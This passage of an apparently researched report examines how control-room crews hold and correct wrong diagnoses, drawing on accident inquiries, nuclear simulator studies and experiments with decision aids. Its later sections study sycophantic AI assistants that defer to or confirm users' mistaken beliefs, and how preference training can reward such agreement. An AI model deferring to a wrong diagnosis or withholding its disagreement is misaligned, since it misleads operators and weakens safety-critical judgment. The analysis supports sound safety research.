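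The sources for these accounts also differ in quality. NTSB had a transcript of conversations in the Enbridge control centre, so the night operator's doubts are on record in the operator's own words. Its account of analyst B dismissing the Sarnia operator came from the Sarnia operator, after the accident. Inferring what people were thinking is harder still. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, objected in a supplementary statement that the inquiry had not examined attitudes directly and could not have, and that it could draw valid conclusions only about actions. If an assistant ever contributes to an accident, investigators will need a log of what the operator typed as well as what the assistant answered, because without the operator's messages they could not tell whether the assistant deferred to the operator or simply made a mistake.

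No accident report can show what would have happened with different advice. The NTSB judged that analyst B had a large influence on the night shift's decisions, but the staff also had weak training, conflicting procedures and a habit of breaking the ten-minute rule. They might have restarted the line even if analyst B had replied, accurately, that the software could not tell them whether there was a leak. A simulator study could test this by giving several crews the same fault but different information.

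## Simulator studies: how crews hold and correct a wrong diagnosis

In the International HRA Empirical Study, researchers at the Halden project ran 14 licensed nuclear crews through simulated accidents and compared the results with the predictions of 13 teams of analysts. The aim was to check human reliability analysis (HRA), the practice of estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task. Lois, Dang and colleagues' *International HRA Empirical Study* (2009) reports the pilot phase, and the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the overall findings. The crews had no AI assistant, so their runs show how trained people cope alone with misleading instruments. Unlike accident reports, the study also covers the crews that got the diagnosis right.

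### A ruptured tube without the usual alarm

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the reactor runs through thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, where relief valves can release it into the air. The crew must work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it before it overfills. The main signs are radiation on the steam side, a rising water level in one steam generator, and falling pressure in the reactor's cooling system.

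In the base scenario, a tube broke and the radiation alarms came on almost at once. All 14 crews noticed them, worked through the general emergency procedure to step 19, which checks for radiation, and moved from there to the tube rupture procedure. According to the NRC, they isolated the steam generator in 10 to 21 minutes, with a median of 15. One crew missed the study's 20-minute limit.

The complex scenario began with a large break in a steam line at almost the same time as the tube rupture. Valves automatically shut off the steam lines, as designed, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation alarms on the steam side. The crews now took 20 to 45 minutes to isolate the leaking steam generator, with a median of about 26, and seven of the 14 missed a 25-minute limit. All 14 eventually isolated it, but at least four did not finish until its level gauge read 100%.

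Every crew could see the water level rising, and many noticed it, but the lack of a radiation alarm held them back. Most of them, perhaps all, did not consider that closed steam lines would show no radiation whether or not a tube had broken. The absence of an alarm therefore gave them very little information, much like FirstEnergy's silent alarm screen in 2003.

### The same stuck valve with two different indicators

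Later in the complex scenario, the crews lowered the reactor's pressure by opening a relief valve, which then failed to close completely, a small version of the fault at Three Mile Island. The indicator showed the valve closed for seven crews, and none of them ordered the backup valve shut within the five minutes allowed. The other seven crews, whose indicator showed the valve open, all gave the order in time.

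If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven misses falling in the same group would have been 1 in 1,716. Fourteen crews are enough to establish an effect this large, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

However, the crews with the false indicator had little contrary evidence to ignore. For five of the six crews, pressure was rising or steady at the next procedure checks, and clearer signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes were up. NRC judged it very unlikely that a crew would have looked beyond the indicator in that time. The result shows how strongly an instrument can influence a crew, but it is weak evidence about fixation, because a crew can show fixation only after contrary evidence has arrived.

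### Gauges stuck above the threshold

The study's other accident was a loss of feedwater, the supply that keeps the steam generators full. Once the generators boil dry, the reactor loses its normal means of cooling. The last resort is "bleed and feed", in which the crew pumps water into the reactor's cooling system and lets it out through relief valves. The procedure called for this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, or when the reactor's pressure rose too high.

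In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck a little above 12% while the steam generators kept emptying. A crew that applied the level criterion literally would have waited indefinitely. Meanwhile, the crew was following the procedure and trying to restore the water supply with another pump, which the researchers had weakened so that it could not restore the supply in time.

The NRC analysed only ten crews in this accident because of simulator problems. When the gauges worked, all ten started bleed and feed before the steam generators were dry, but when the gauges were stuck, seven started 4 to 24 minutes too late. Those seven still acted within the further 25 minutes the study allowed for preventing core damage.

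Only one of the three successful crews worked out that the gauges were wrong, and the study's expert gave it 1 out of 5 because it then waited too long to act. The other two succeeded because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met the alternative criterion. Scoring a crew and an assistant by outcome alone will count lucky runs like these as correct diagnoses.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes a smaller study, in which four crews faced a version of the feedwater accident on a US plant's simulator. A backup pump started and its instruments showed full flow, but a valve in the wrong position diverted all the water, and nothing in the control room showed the valve's position. Because the instruments showed flow, the plant computer gave no top-level warning that the reactor was losing its cooling. All four crews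 still started bleed and feed within the 45-minute limit. One likely reason is that their level gauges worked and showed the steam generators emptying, so the crews had a true reading to compare with the false one. At Halden, the criterion depended on the gauges that were faulty.

Once a US crew had restored the water supply, a tube broke in the first steam generator to receive water, and the incoming water could hide the leak. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the leak in time. In a separate run with an ordinary tube rupture, all three observed crews isolated the leak, but they had hours, compared with about 40 minutes when incoming water could hide it.

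| Task | Missed the limit with clear indications | Missed it with misleading indications |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator (Halden) | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Shut the valve behind the leaking relief valve (Halden) | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are dry (Halden) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator (US) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

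### What 14 crews can establish

The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. All 14 crews took longer on the complex tube rupture than on the simple one, and a wrong or missing indication made crews perform worse in nearly every comparison.

These studies are weak evidence of how often crews fail. Seven failures in 14 give a standard 95% confidence interval of 23% to 77%. The four US successes are even weaker evidence, because four crews in a row would succeed one time in 16 even if half of all such crews would fail. The Halden crews all came from one plant, used unfamiliar screens and were short-staffed, with three people each. The researchers based some of the time limits on trainers' expectations, so missing one often meant only that a crew was slower than it should have been. They also chose accidents that are rare in real plants. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating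 Crew Performance* warns against assuming that the problems are common in today's plants.

The feedwater runs also cannot separate the effects of the stuck gauges and the distracting pump failure, because every crew in the complex version had both.

Still, the analysts who tried to predict the results tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some had left diagnosis out of their estimates, apparently because they assumed good procedures would be enough for the crews to succeed.

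One crew's results suggest that more double-checking can delay operators. In the base version of the tube rupture, this crew held a meeting and verified everything thoroughly although the diagnosis was obvious, and it was the only crew to miss the time limit. The same crew was on time in the complex version.

### How a wrong diagnosis lasts

The crews' first explanation was usually correct but incomplete. At Halden, a steam line had in fact broken. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), an earlier American study, analysed 38 runs by crews at two plants. In one scenario, a relief valve leaked while the crews were cooling the plant down, which lowers the reactor's pressure much as a leak does. Two crews at first attributed the symptoms to the cooldown and decided against starting an emergency water supply.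 Most crews realised that the cooldown could not account for everything they were seeing and looked for a leak. In each scenario, though, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had trouble finding the source of the problem.

A true but incomplete explanation is hard to dislodge because new readings arrive one at a time, and each can be explained without abandoning it. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-examined recordings of five crews at Halden facing accidents that their procedures did not fully cover. In one accident, a steam generator developed a small leak, and eight minutes later a second one developed a much larger leak. A radiation detector can pick up radiation from a larger leak nearby, an effect that operators call "shine", so the smaller leak was easy to dismiss. Three of the five crews proceeded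 as if only one steam generator was leaking at any given time. Some crews first blamed shine for the readings from the steam generator with the larger leak, then switched to blaming it for the readings from the other one, still assuming that there was a single leak.

After that, a crew can follow its procedures correctly and still go wrong, because it has taken the wrong branch. At one step in the complex tube rupture, crews were to move to a procedure for stopping the emergency water supply if they judged that the reactor's pressure was stable or rising. The pressure was often just starting to fall at that point, which the cooling of the plant could explain. Six of the 14 crews ended up in that procedure.

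One of the slowest crews reached the step about 13 minutes into its run. The reactor operator seems to have gone by the current value instead of the downward trend, and the crew changed procedures. The crew held two meetings, and at 19 minutes the shift supervisor ordered a restart of the general procedure. Someone mentioned a tube rupture soon afterwards, but nobody acted on it. At 25 minutes the operator tried to shut off the steam lines, which had closed automatically at the start. After hearing that steam in the turbine building was clearing, the crew concluded that it had isolated a break in the steam system. There had been such a break. The supervisor didn't order the switch to the tube rupture procedure until almost 31 minutes, and the reactor operator still hesitated because there was no radiation.

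Another slow crew attributed the rising water level to a break in the feedwater piping and sent someone to look for it. The operators in the Marshall case kept their explanation in the same way, by finding a separate reason for each reading that didn't fit.

### What ended the error

Crews corrected a wrong diagnosis mainly by using a second indication of the same fault. In the complex tube rupture, 12 of the 14 crews switched to the right procedure because of the water level. The other two switched because of a radiation reading, and one of them was the slowest crew, at 45 minutes. In the feedwater accident, the stuck gauges became easier to spot once the steam generators were dry, because the plotted levels were then flat lines at different heights.

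Five of the 14 crews found a procedure step that prompted or confirmed the switch, while the other nine relied on their own knowledge. One crew that had taken the wrong branch switched three minutes after its supervisor read the foldout page, a list of conditions to watch for throughout a procedure. Another crew had opened the same page but not read it carefully. After restarting the general procedure, one crew moved to the right procedure in about three minutes, and the slow crew described above took about eleven.

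One crew's supervisor suggested that the steam generator with the rising level might be getting water from somewhere else. The crew closed a remaining feedwater valve to be sure that no feed was going in, and half a minute later the supervisor ordered the switch. This was a good check, since a steam generator with no feed should not keep filling unless a tube is leaking. But another crew had already closed off the feed at about 14 minutes and then argued for nearly seven more, because it still trusted the radiation check, which was worthless here, and could not reconcile the missing radiation with the rising level.

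Colleagues who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis did not always get it corrected, which matters for any assistant expected to do the same. In the fastest crew, the reactor operator wanted to take the wrong branch, but the assistant operator suggested a tube rupture and the reactor operator agreed. In the feedwater accident, only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong. It did so because its reactor operator noticed the levels and persuaded the supervisor, who was under stress and may have been slow to take in the warning. In another crew, the operators also suspected the gauges, but the supervisor did not agree, and the crew acted seven minutes late.

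Andersen and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a reactor operator and a shift technical advisor suggested several times that the crew test the second steam generator. The unit supervisor disagreed, and the crew dropped the idea. The advisor's post was created after Three Mile Island to provide independent advice. Crews with an advisor did no better overall than crews without one, but with only five crews this is weak evidence. In each of these cases, the dissenter had the right answer or asked the right question, and what happened next depended on the person in charge.

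Information from outside the control room had a quicker effect in one case. An experimenter playing a field operator phoned a crew to report radiation in both steam generators, and the crew promptly began isolating the second. The caller reported a measurement, unlike the dissenters in the other control room, who had made a suggestion. The comparison is loose because the experimenter chose to make the call, and a real crew might never have received it. Two other crews sent someone to take samples, which could have shown the same thing, but never followed up, though a reminder might have been enough to make them do so.

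In the second accident that Andersen and colleagues studied, the crews that searched for leaks beyond what the procedures required moved through those procedures about as fast as the others, so the extra searching did not obviously slow them down, either.

### Whether confirmation bias is the right name

Reviewers who know how a run ended can find confirmation bias in the crews that were wrong. When a crew sticks to its first explanation and turns out to be right, it looks decisive, and reviewers don't check the recording for bias.

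The study by Andersen and colleagues is open to this objection. They reused recordings made for another purpose, compared crews according to their performance scores, and call their own findings exploratory. They specified two signs of bias, persisting in early hypotheses and searching for supporting evidence, but a crew whose first hypothesis is correct also persists in it. Some of their evidence depends on wording. They count one crew's request for a local sample to "back that up" as a sign of bias, although a sample can support or contradict a hypothesis.

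A fairer test uses features of the crews' behaviour that do not depend on the outcome, such as whether they had taken in the contrary evidence. Of the seven late crews in the feedwater accident, three never displayed the trends that would have exposed the stuck gauges. Two displayed them but were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to analyse them. The remaining two doubted the gauges but kept working on the water supply, as their procedure directed. Only the supervisor who rejected the operators' doubts plausibly discounted evidence because it conflicted with a belief. Overload and a competing goal explain the other cases at least as well.

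The relief valve results support the same conclusion. The indicator determined the result for all 14 crews, whereas a tendency in the operators should have caused misses by some crews in each group.

Not all the crews were consistent from one accident to the next. One of the five crews in the Andersen study never followed up on its samples in the first accident, but in the second it talked to field operators throughout and found both leaks. Another crew searched actively in both accidents.

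The label fits best where crews gave weight to a reading that could not help them tell whether a tube had broken. With the steam lines closed, no radiation would have shown either way, and we can establish this without knowing how any run ended. Giving weight to the missing radiation resembles the one-sided testing that Nickerson describes. But it was reasonable for the crews to rely on radiation, because their procedure told them to check it and it had led all 14 crews to the right diagnosis in the base scenario.

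Confirmation bias describes a few of these episodes fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for most of the late crews' delays. Urging a crew to keep an open mind would have done little for operators who had not displayed a trend or did not realise that a closed steam line cannot show radiation. They needed to see the trend or be told that the radiation check was uninformative, and an assistant could show or tell them this without first deciding whether the crew was biased.

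## Experiments on people using diagnostic aids

The simulator crews had no software to consult. Researchers test the effect of an aid by giving the same cases to people with and without one, or by varying its output, and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments measure how often a wrong output leads someone into an error, and far fewer examine what happens when the aid agrees with someone who is already wrong.

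Researchers need different comparisons to measure the errors an aid leads people into and the errors it keeps them from correcting. An aid leads people into an error when they had the right diagnosis, or would have reached it, and adopt the aid's wrong one instead. Researchers can count these cases by asking for a diagnosis before and after the advice. This method misses the harm of confirming an error, because the operator gives the same wrong diagnosis both times. Suppose 100 operators hold the same wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 30 of them would notice a contrary reading and correct themselves in time, but with an aid that agrees with them, only 10 would. The aid has then caused 20 failures, which researchers can detect only by including a comparison group that starts with the same wrong diagnosis and gets no confirmation.

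### Technicians, pilots and a simulated chemical plant

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports an early study of technicians who used an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules, to find faults in equipment. The program directed the work by asking the technicians for observations. Technicians who kept diagnosing the fault themselves did better than those who passively followed instructions, because someone had to notice when the program went wrong. However, the technicians chose how actively to work, so the active ones may have done better because they were more capable.

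In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of a program for rerouting a flight around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the program displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. The task is planning rather than diagnosis, but as in a control room, experienced people must judge a suggestion against uncertain data.

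In one case, the researchers knew the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so its route passed between two large thunderstorms that might have grown together. Of the ten pilots given the suggestion automatically, four chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who drew their own. The paper gives no significance test for this result. If the suggestion had made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against one would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so this result alone is weak evidence.

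The program's influence is much clearer in an easier case, where its route was reasonable. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes took it, but only two of the ten who drew their own did. Most of the other eight stayed farther from the storm. Four of the ten who drew their own worked out routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

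Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. Pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to look closely at the map near the storm, and seeing how close the next leg would pass made them think the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who were shown a finished route mostly looked at the national map and decided the route was fine. The researchers had not predicted this effect for that case, and remarked that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the pilots had.

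The pilots who chose the poor route had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten who were shown it automatically worked out at least one quite different route in detail. Several found the better western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then accepted the suggested route without asking how far they could trust the forecast there. One of them later told the researchers that the western route was preferable. An operator could likewise reject a rival diagnosis because one reading did not fit it, and never test the suggested diagnosis as hard. Telling that operator to consider alternatives would not help much, because these pilots did consider them.

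The suggestions also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went round the slower side of a storm, and three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten who saw a suggestion took the faster side.

The experiments closest to a control room with an AI assistant for operators used a simulated formaldehyde plant. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with a program trained to choose control settings, and was not a language model. It displayed the likely cause of a fault, the possible consequences and a shortened procedure, sometimes before the first alarm.

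Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, split 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI assistant. Everyone faced the same three faults, the hardest of which came with an alarm flood.

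The AI made people faster on the two easier faults. When a tank's nitrogen supply failed, those with the AI took their first control action 63 seconds after the fault on average, compared with 267 seconds for those with on-screen procedures alone. Part of that gain came from a warning that arrived before the alarm. Error rates did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three scenarios, and in the hardest scenario the AI group did not do significantly better on any outcome measure.

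Sorting the alarms by priority reduced errors in the hardest scenario, compared with leaving them unsorted (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two would look significant by chance. It would still be useful to know whether a plant with a badly organised alarm list gains more from fixing the list than from adding an assistant.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the AI in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, which appears to analyze the same experiment. They compared 47 people with and without the AI and reported better overall performance without it. But they ranked overall performance by recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster, so the two results are hard to reconcile. They would be consistent if higher numbers on the performance scale meant worse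 performance. The researchers also averaged the three scenarios, which would hide a benefit confined to the easier ones.

Neither analysis shows what happens when the AI is wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated its recommended settings as optimal and scored people on how closely they followed them. Participants could not tell the AI what they thought was happening, so it could not defer to them. The AI group scored lower on situation awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing), which could make a wrong output harder to catch.

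Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many of their student participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Several did not notice its suggestions straight away. Some tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Often there was no real conflict, because the AI's steps were mostly a shorter version of the procedure. An assistant that contradicts an operator's diagnosis would create a real one, and if operators react as these students did, they may stop using the assistant instead of rechecking the diagnosis.

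Little of this research has tested licensed operators. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on software that helps nuclear operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut errors by 25%, but the participants were 32 graduate students standing in for new operators. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a 2025 review for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues concluded that researchers had not yet studied trust in language models in connection with the risks particular to nuclear plant operations. They were extending their experiments to compare university students with laboratory employees, but this would still not test working crews.

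### Being led into an error

Most of the data on wrong advice comes from medicine, where researchers can show many clinicians the same case and control what the aid tells them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects some of this data for nuclear risk analysts. In the studies it cites, between 6% and 11% of consultations were negative, meaning that a clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) found a similar rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts' overall accuracy improved with the AI, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed these errors.

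These rates depend on how often the aid is wrong, since only wrong advice can cause a negative consultation. When researchers deliberately made an electrocardiogram-reading system inaccurate, the accuracy of the trainee doctors using it fell from 57% to 48%.

The most useful comparison in Stein's review comes from a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, which tested good and bad advice on the same kind of case. An accurate model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, clinicians' accuracy would improve on average only if they received the biased advice in fewer than about 20% to 28% of cases. A well-tested aid should give bad advice less often than that, but its faults are unlikely to be spread evenly over a year's work. If a plant's assistant misreads one type of transmitter, for example,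 operators will get bad advice in every disturbance involving that type.

Adding an explanation to the biased advice made little difference. Accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement over biased advice alone was not statistically significant. This is a reason for control room designers not to rely on explanations to help operators spot a wrong diagnosis. However, the experiment tested only one form of explanation, and a display of the actual pressure trend might work better.

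The largest effect was in nursing. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own summary of their experiment, reports on 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses who each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. Compared with working alone, the participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

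A fall of more than 100% is possible if the score is the gap between a nurse's concern for emergency patients and for the rest. A fall of 100% closes the gap, and a larger one reverses it, so that the nurse worries more about the non-emergency patients. The nurses found some of these cases easy without the AI, but they lost their advantage on the cases where the AI was weak, even though a person and an aid with different weaknesses should be able to compensate for each other. The researchers doubt that laziness was the reason, because the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong.

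People are also poor at predicting how they will react. In flight simulator studies that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not. An operator who says in an interview that they would never trust an assistant over the gauges is therefore giving weak evidence of what they would do in an alarm flood.

At Marshall, the first analyst led the operator into an error in this sense, but by the second restart the other analyst was confirming an error the crew had already made.

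### Being confirmed in an error already made

Rosbach and colleagues studied the second effect in a companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), also with 28 pathology experts estimating tumour cells. They examined cases in which an expert's own estimate and the AI's output were wrong in a similar way. The experts' final answers stayed closer to the AI's advice when its error resembled their own, and the link was statistically significant.

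This is the closest match to false confirmation in the experimental literature on diagnosis, but it does not show how much harm the confirmation did. If the AI's advice matched an expert's original estimate, the expert could ignore the advice, repeat that estimate, and still end up close to the advice. Some of the agreement would therefore be expected even if the AI had no influence. To isolate the AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how often the same experts correct the same mistakes without it.

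Time pressure seemed to weaken the link, which is surprising if people use confirmation as a shortcut when they are busy. In the companion study, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but the consequences seemed to be worse when they did. With 28 participants, neither result is much evidence about a control room with forty alarms waiting. The sizes of the two effects also can't be compared, because one paper reports a rate of changed answers and the other a statistical association.

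In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists received AI recommendations on triage, the sorting of patients by the care they need. They trusted a recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own judgment.

Trusting an aid more because it agrees with one's own judgment is partly reasonable. Suppose a psychologist is right 80% of the time and thinks an unfamiliar aid is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, a good aid will agree with the psychologist in 74% of cases and a poor one in 56%. Agreement is therefore evidence of quality, and after ten agreements in a row the psychologist should be about 94% sure that the aid is good.

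A deferential aid would produce the same ten agreements however well or badly it could diagnose faults. An operator who doesn't suspect deference will learn to trust such an assistant over months of routine disturbances, most of which the operator diagnosed correctly anyway. The assistant's agreement will then influence the operator most on the day the operator is wrong. If the plant surveyed its operators, they would say they trusted the assistant.

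Bo and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They built two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one much less so, and had 24 novices use both while debugging machine learning models. Debugging is a fair stand-in for fault diagnosis, since the user sees symptoms, suspects a cause and tries a remedy. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time relying on unhelpful answers. Most did not detect the excessive sycophancy.

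This experiment allows a comparison that the pathology study doesn't, because similar users with similar misconceptions could get either chatbot. Its weaknesses are the small sample and the use of novices, who hold more misconceptions than experts and have less knowledge to check a confident answer against. The researchers also made the two chatbots differ on purpose, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be with an ordinary product.

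Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had far more participants than the debugging task and a similar result. The two make it fairly likely that confirmation stops people from correcting errors they would otherwise have corrected. It is still unknown how often this would happen to a trained operator.

### Whether a person with an aid beats the better of the two

If people could tell when an aid was right, they would do better with it than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments to see whether they do. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, which would include diagnosis.

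The result also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to overrule advice. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since. If the pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone.

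The earlier two-cause example shows how demanding the standard is. Over 1,000 disturbances, the operator and the candid assistant agree correctly in 720 and disagree in 260. If the operator settles a share *q* of the disagreements correctly, the number of right diagnoses is

720 + 260*q*.

The operator must have a *q* above 69% to get more cases right than the 900 the assistant gets right on its own. Always following the assistant gives a *q* of 69%, so the operator has to be better than that at telling which of them is right. The nursing students could not reliably do this.

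An operator can't meet the standard with a sycophantic assistant. If the assistant withholds half its disagreements, the operator sees 760 correct agreements and 130 disagreements. An operator who settled all 130 correctly would reach 890 correct diagnoses, ten fewer than the assistant would have achieved by giving its own diagnosis each time. More skill or training can't make up the difference, because the operator doesn't know about the disagreements the assistant withheld.

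These findings do not mean that a plant should simply follow its assistant. Expecting an operator and assistant together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, and avoiding the worst errors may matter more than average performance. The assistant's accuracy in rare accidents is also hard to establish, and the operator may diagnose those accidents better.

Designing an assistant also involves a trade-off between leading operators into errors and confirming errors they have already made. Suppose a candid assistant is 90% accurate, and operators abandon a correct diagnosis in 10% of the cases where it wrongly contradicts them and a wrong diagnosis in half the cases where it rightly contradicts them. These rates are invented, though the 10% is not far from the clinical figures.

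| Operator wrong in | Errors before advice | New errors from wrong dissent | Errors corrected | Errors after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 200 | 8 | 90 | 118 |
| 2% of cases | 20 | about 10 | 9 | about 21 |

An assistant that flags apparent mistakes in operators' diagnoses prevents many errors when operators are often wrong. When they are nearly always right, it causes about as many errors as it prevents, unless they run a quick check before changing their minds.

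### From clinicians and students to control room crews

Control room crews differ from the people in these experiments in several ways, and some of the differences, most obviously expertise, should protect them. Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices, though not immune. But AI Frontiers states that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Layton and colleagues likewise found no apparent relationship between their pilots' flying experience and performance, although all 30 pilots were experienced and the groups were small. It seems reasonable to expect a smaller effect in licensed operators than in students, but not to assume there will be none.

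In an experiment that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. That experiment tested missed warnings, and a team might do better against a wrong diagnosis if one member already doubts it and can object. But in the Halden crews, several operators who had the right idea could not persuade their supervisor. An assistant that sided with the supervisor would have made their task harder, while one that sided with the doubter might have helped. None of the experiments above tested either situation.

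Stein cites evidence that people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, and that complying with a procedure did not give the same protection. A shift supervisor is personally responsible, but an assistant is one more party that might appear to have done the checking. People at Marshall may already have made this mistake about each other.

Crews can check an assistant's output against procedures, whereas the clinicians reading a written case mostly had nothing to compare it with. Participants in the formaldehyde study often preferred the procedures to the AI. A procedure doesn't protect the crew if it depends on the faulty reading, as happened with the stuck level gauges at Halden. It may also offer less protection if the assistant selects or summarises it.

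Simulator training is probably the crews' best advantage. Stein notes that training in which the automation actually fails reduces pilots' automation bias more than a warning that it might fail. Control rooms with simulators could train crews the same way, by having the assistant agree with them when they are wrong.

Other differences suggest that experiments may understate the problem. Researchers need enough wrong advice to study, so they make their aids fail far more often than a plant would accept. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones, a balance chosen to keep people from coming to distrust the system. An operator whose assistant has been right for a year has much less reason to stay alert than these participants had. Stein worries about a review aid that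 is 95% accurate, because its users may have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort by the time it makes a serious mistake.

Medical cases also tend to end with a single answer. In a control room, readings keep arriving after the diagnosis, so a crew may correct a wrong diagnosis within minutes. The main harm from false confirmation is therefore likely to be delay, which a count of right and wrong answers does not measure. At San Pedro Bay, an extra hour would have put more oil in the water even if the controllers had eventually reached the right diagnosis.

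## Tests of language models given a wrong diagnosis

In the experiments on people, researchers controlled what the aid told its users. To test the aid itself, researchers give a language model the same problem with and without somebody's wrong answer and count how often its own answer changes. Most of these tests use trivia or exam questions, but two recent studies used technical faults, including some in a simulated chemical plant.

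### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually finish a chat model by training it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices, then adjust the chat model until its answers score well on that prediction. If raters favour agreement a little more often than the facts justify, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Sharma and colleagues examined an earlier generation of assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to O'Brien's *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (2026), they concluded that sycophancy was general among these assistants and that human preference judgments were probably part of the cause.

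Fault diagnosis seems especially exposed to this problem because a rater who cannot check a diagnosis must judge it mostly by whether it sounds right, and a diagnosis the rater already believes will sound right. A plant that tuned its assistant on operators' ratings could recreate the problem, because operators would give most ratings before anyone had confirmed the fault's cause.

Training models to be warmer can also make them agree more with users' incorrect beliefs, according to research cited in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026).

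### Flattery and factual agreement

In March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases on average.

These questions were about personal conduct, with no fault to find and no instrument readings to contradict. Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy, which need not involve agreeing with a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that the user did what was right for them, the model flatters the user while rejecting their claim.

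Flattery and factual agreement also seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently. The 49% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would drop a correct diagnosis. It also comes from models, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, that are older than most of those in the tests below.

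### What a flip rate can hide

The usual measure of factual sycophancy is the flip rate, which is how often an assistant abandons a correct diagnosis after someone suggests a wrong one. Some researchers count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on 11 frontier models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had committed to, and one scripted line from the user. A matched control left that line out. The models' ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only challenged them, a difference that a single score can conceal. A plant that tested its assistant with "Are you sure?" would therefore learn little about how it responds when an operator asserts a diagnosis, such as "It's the transmitter."

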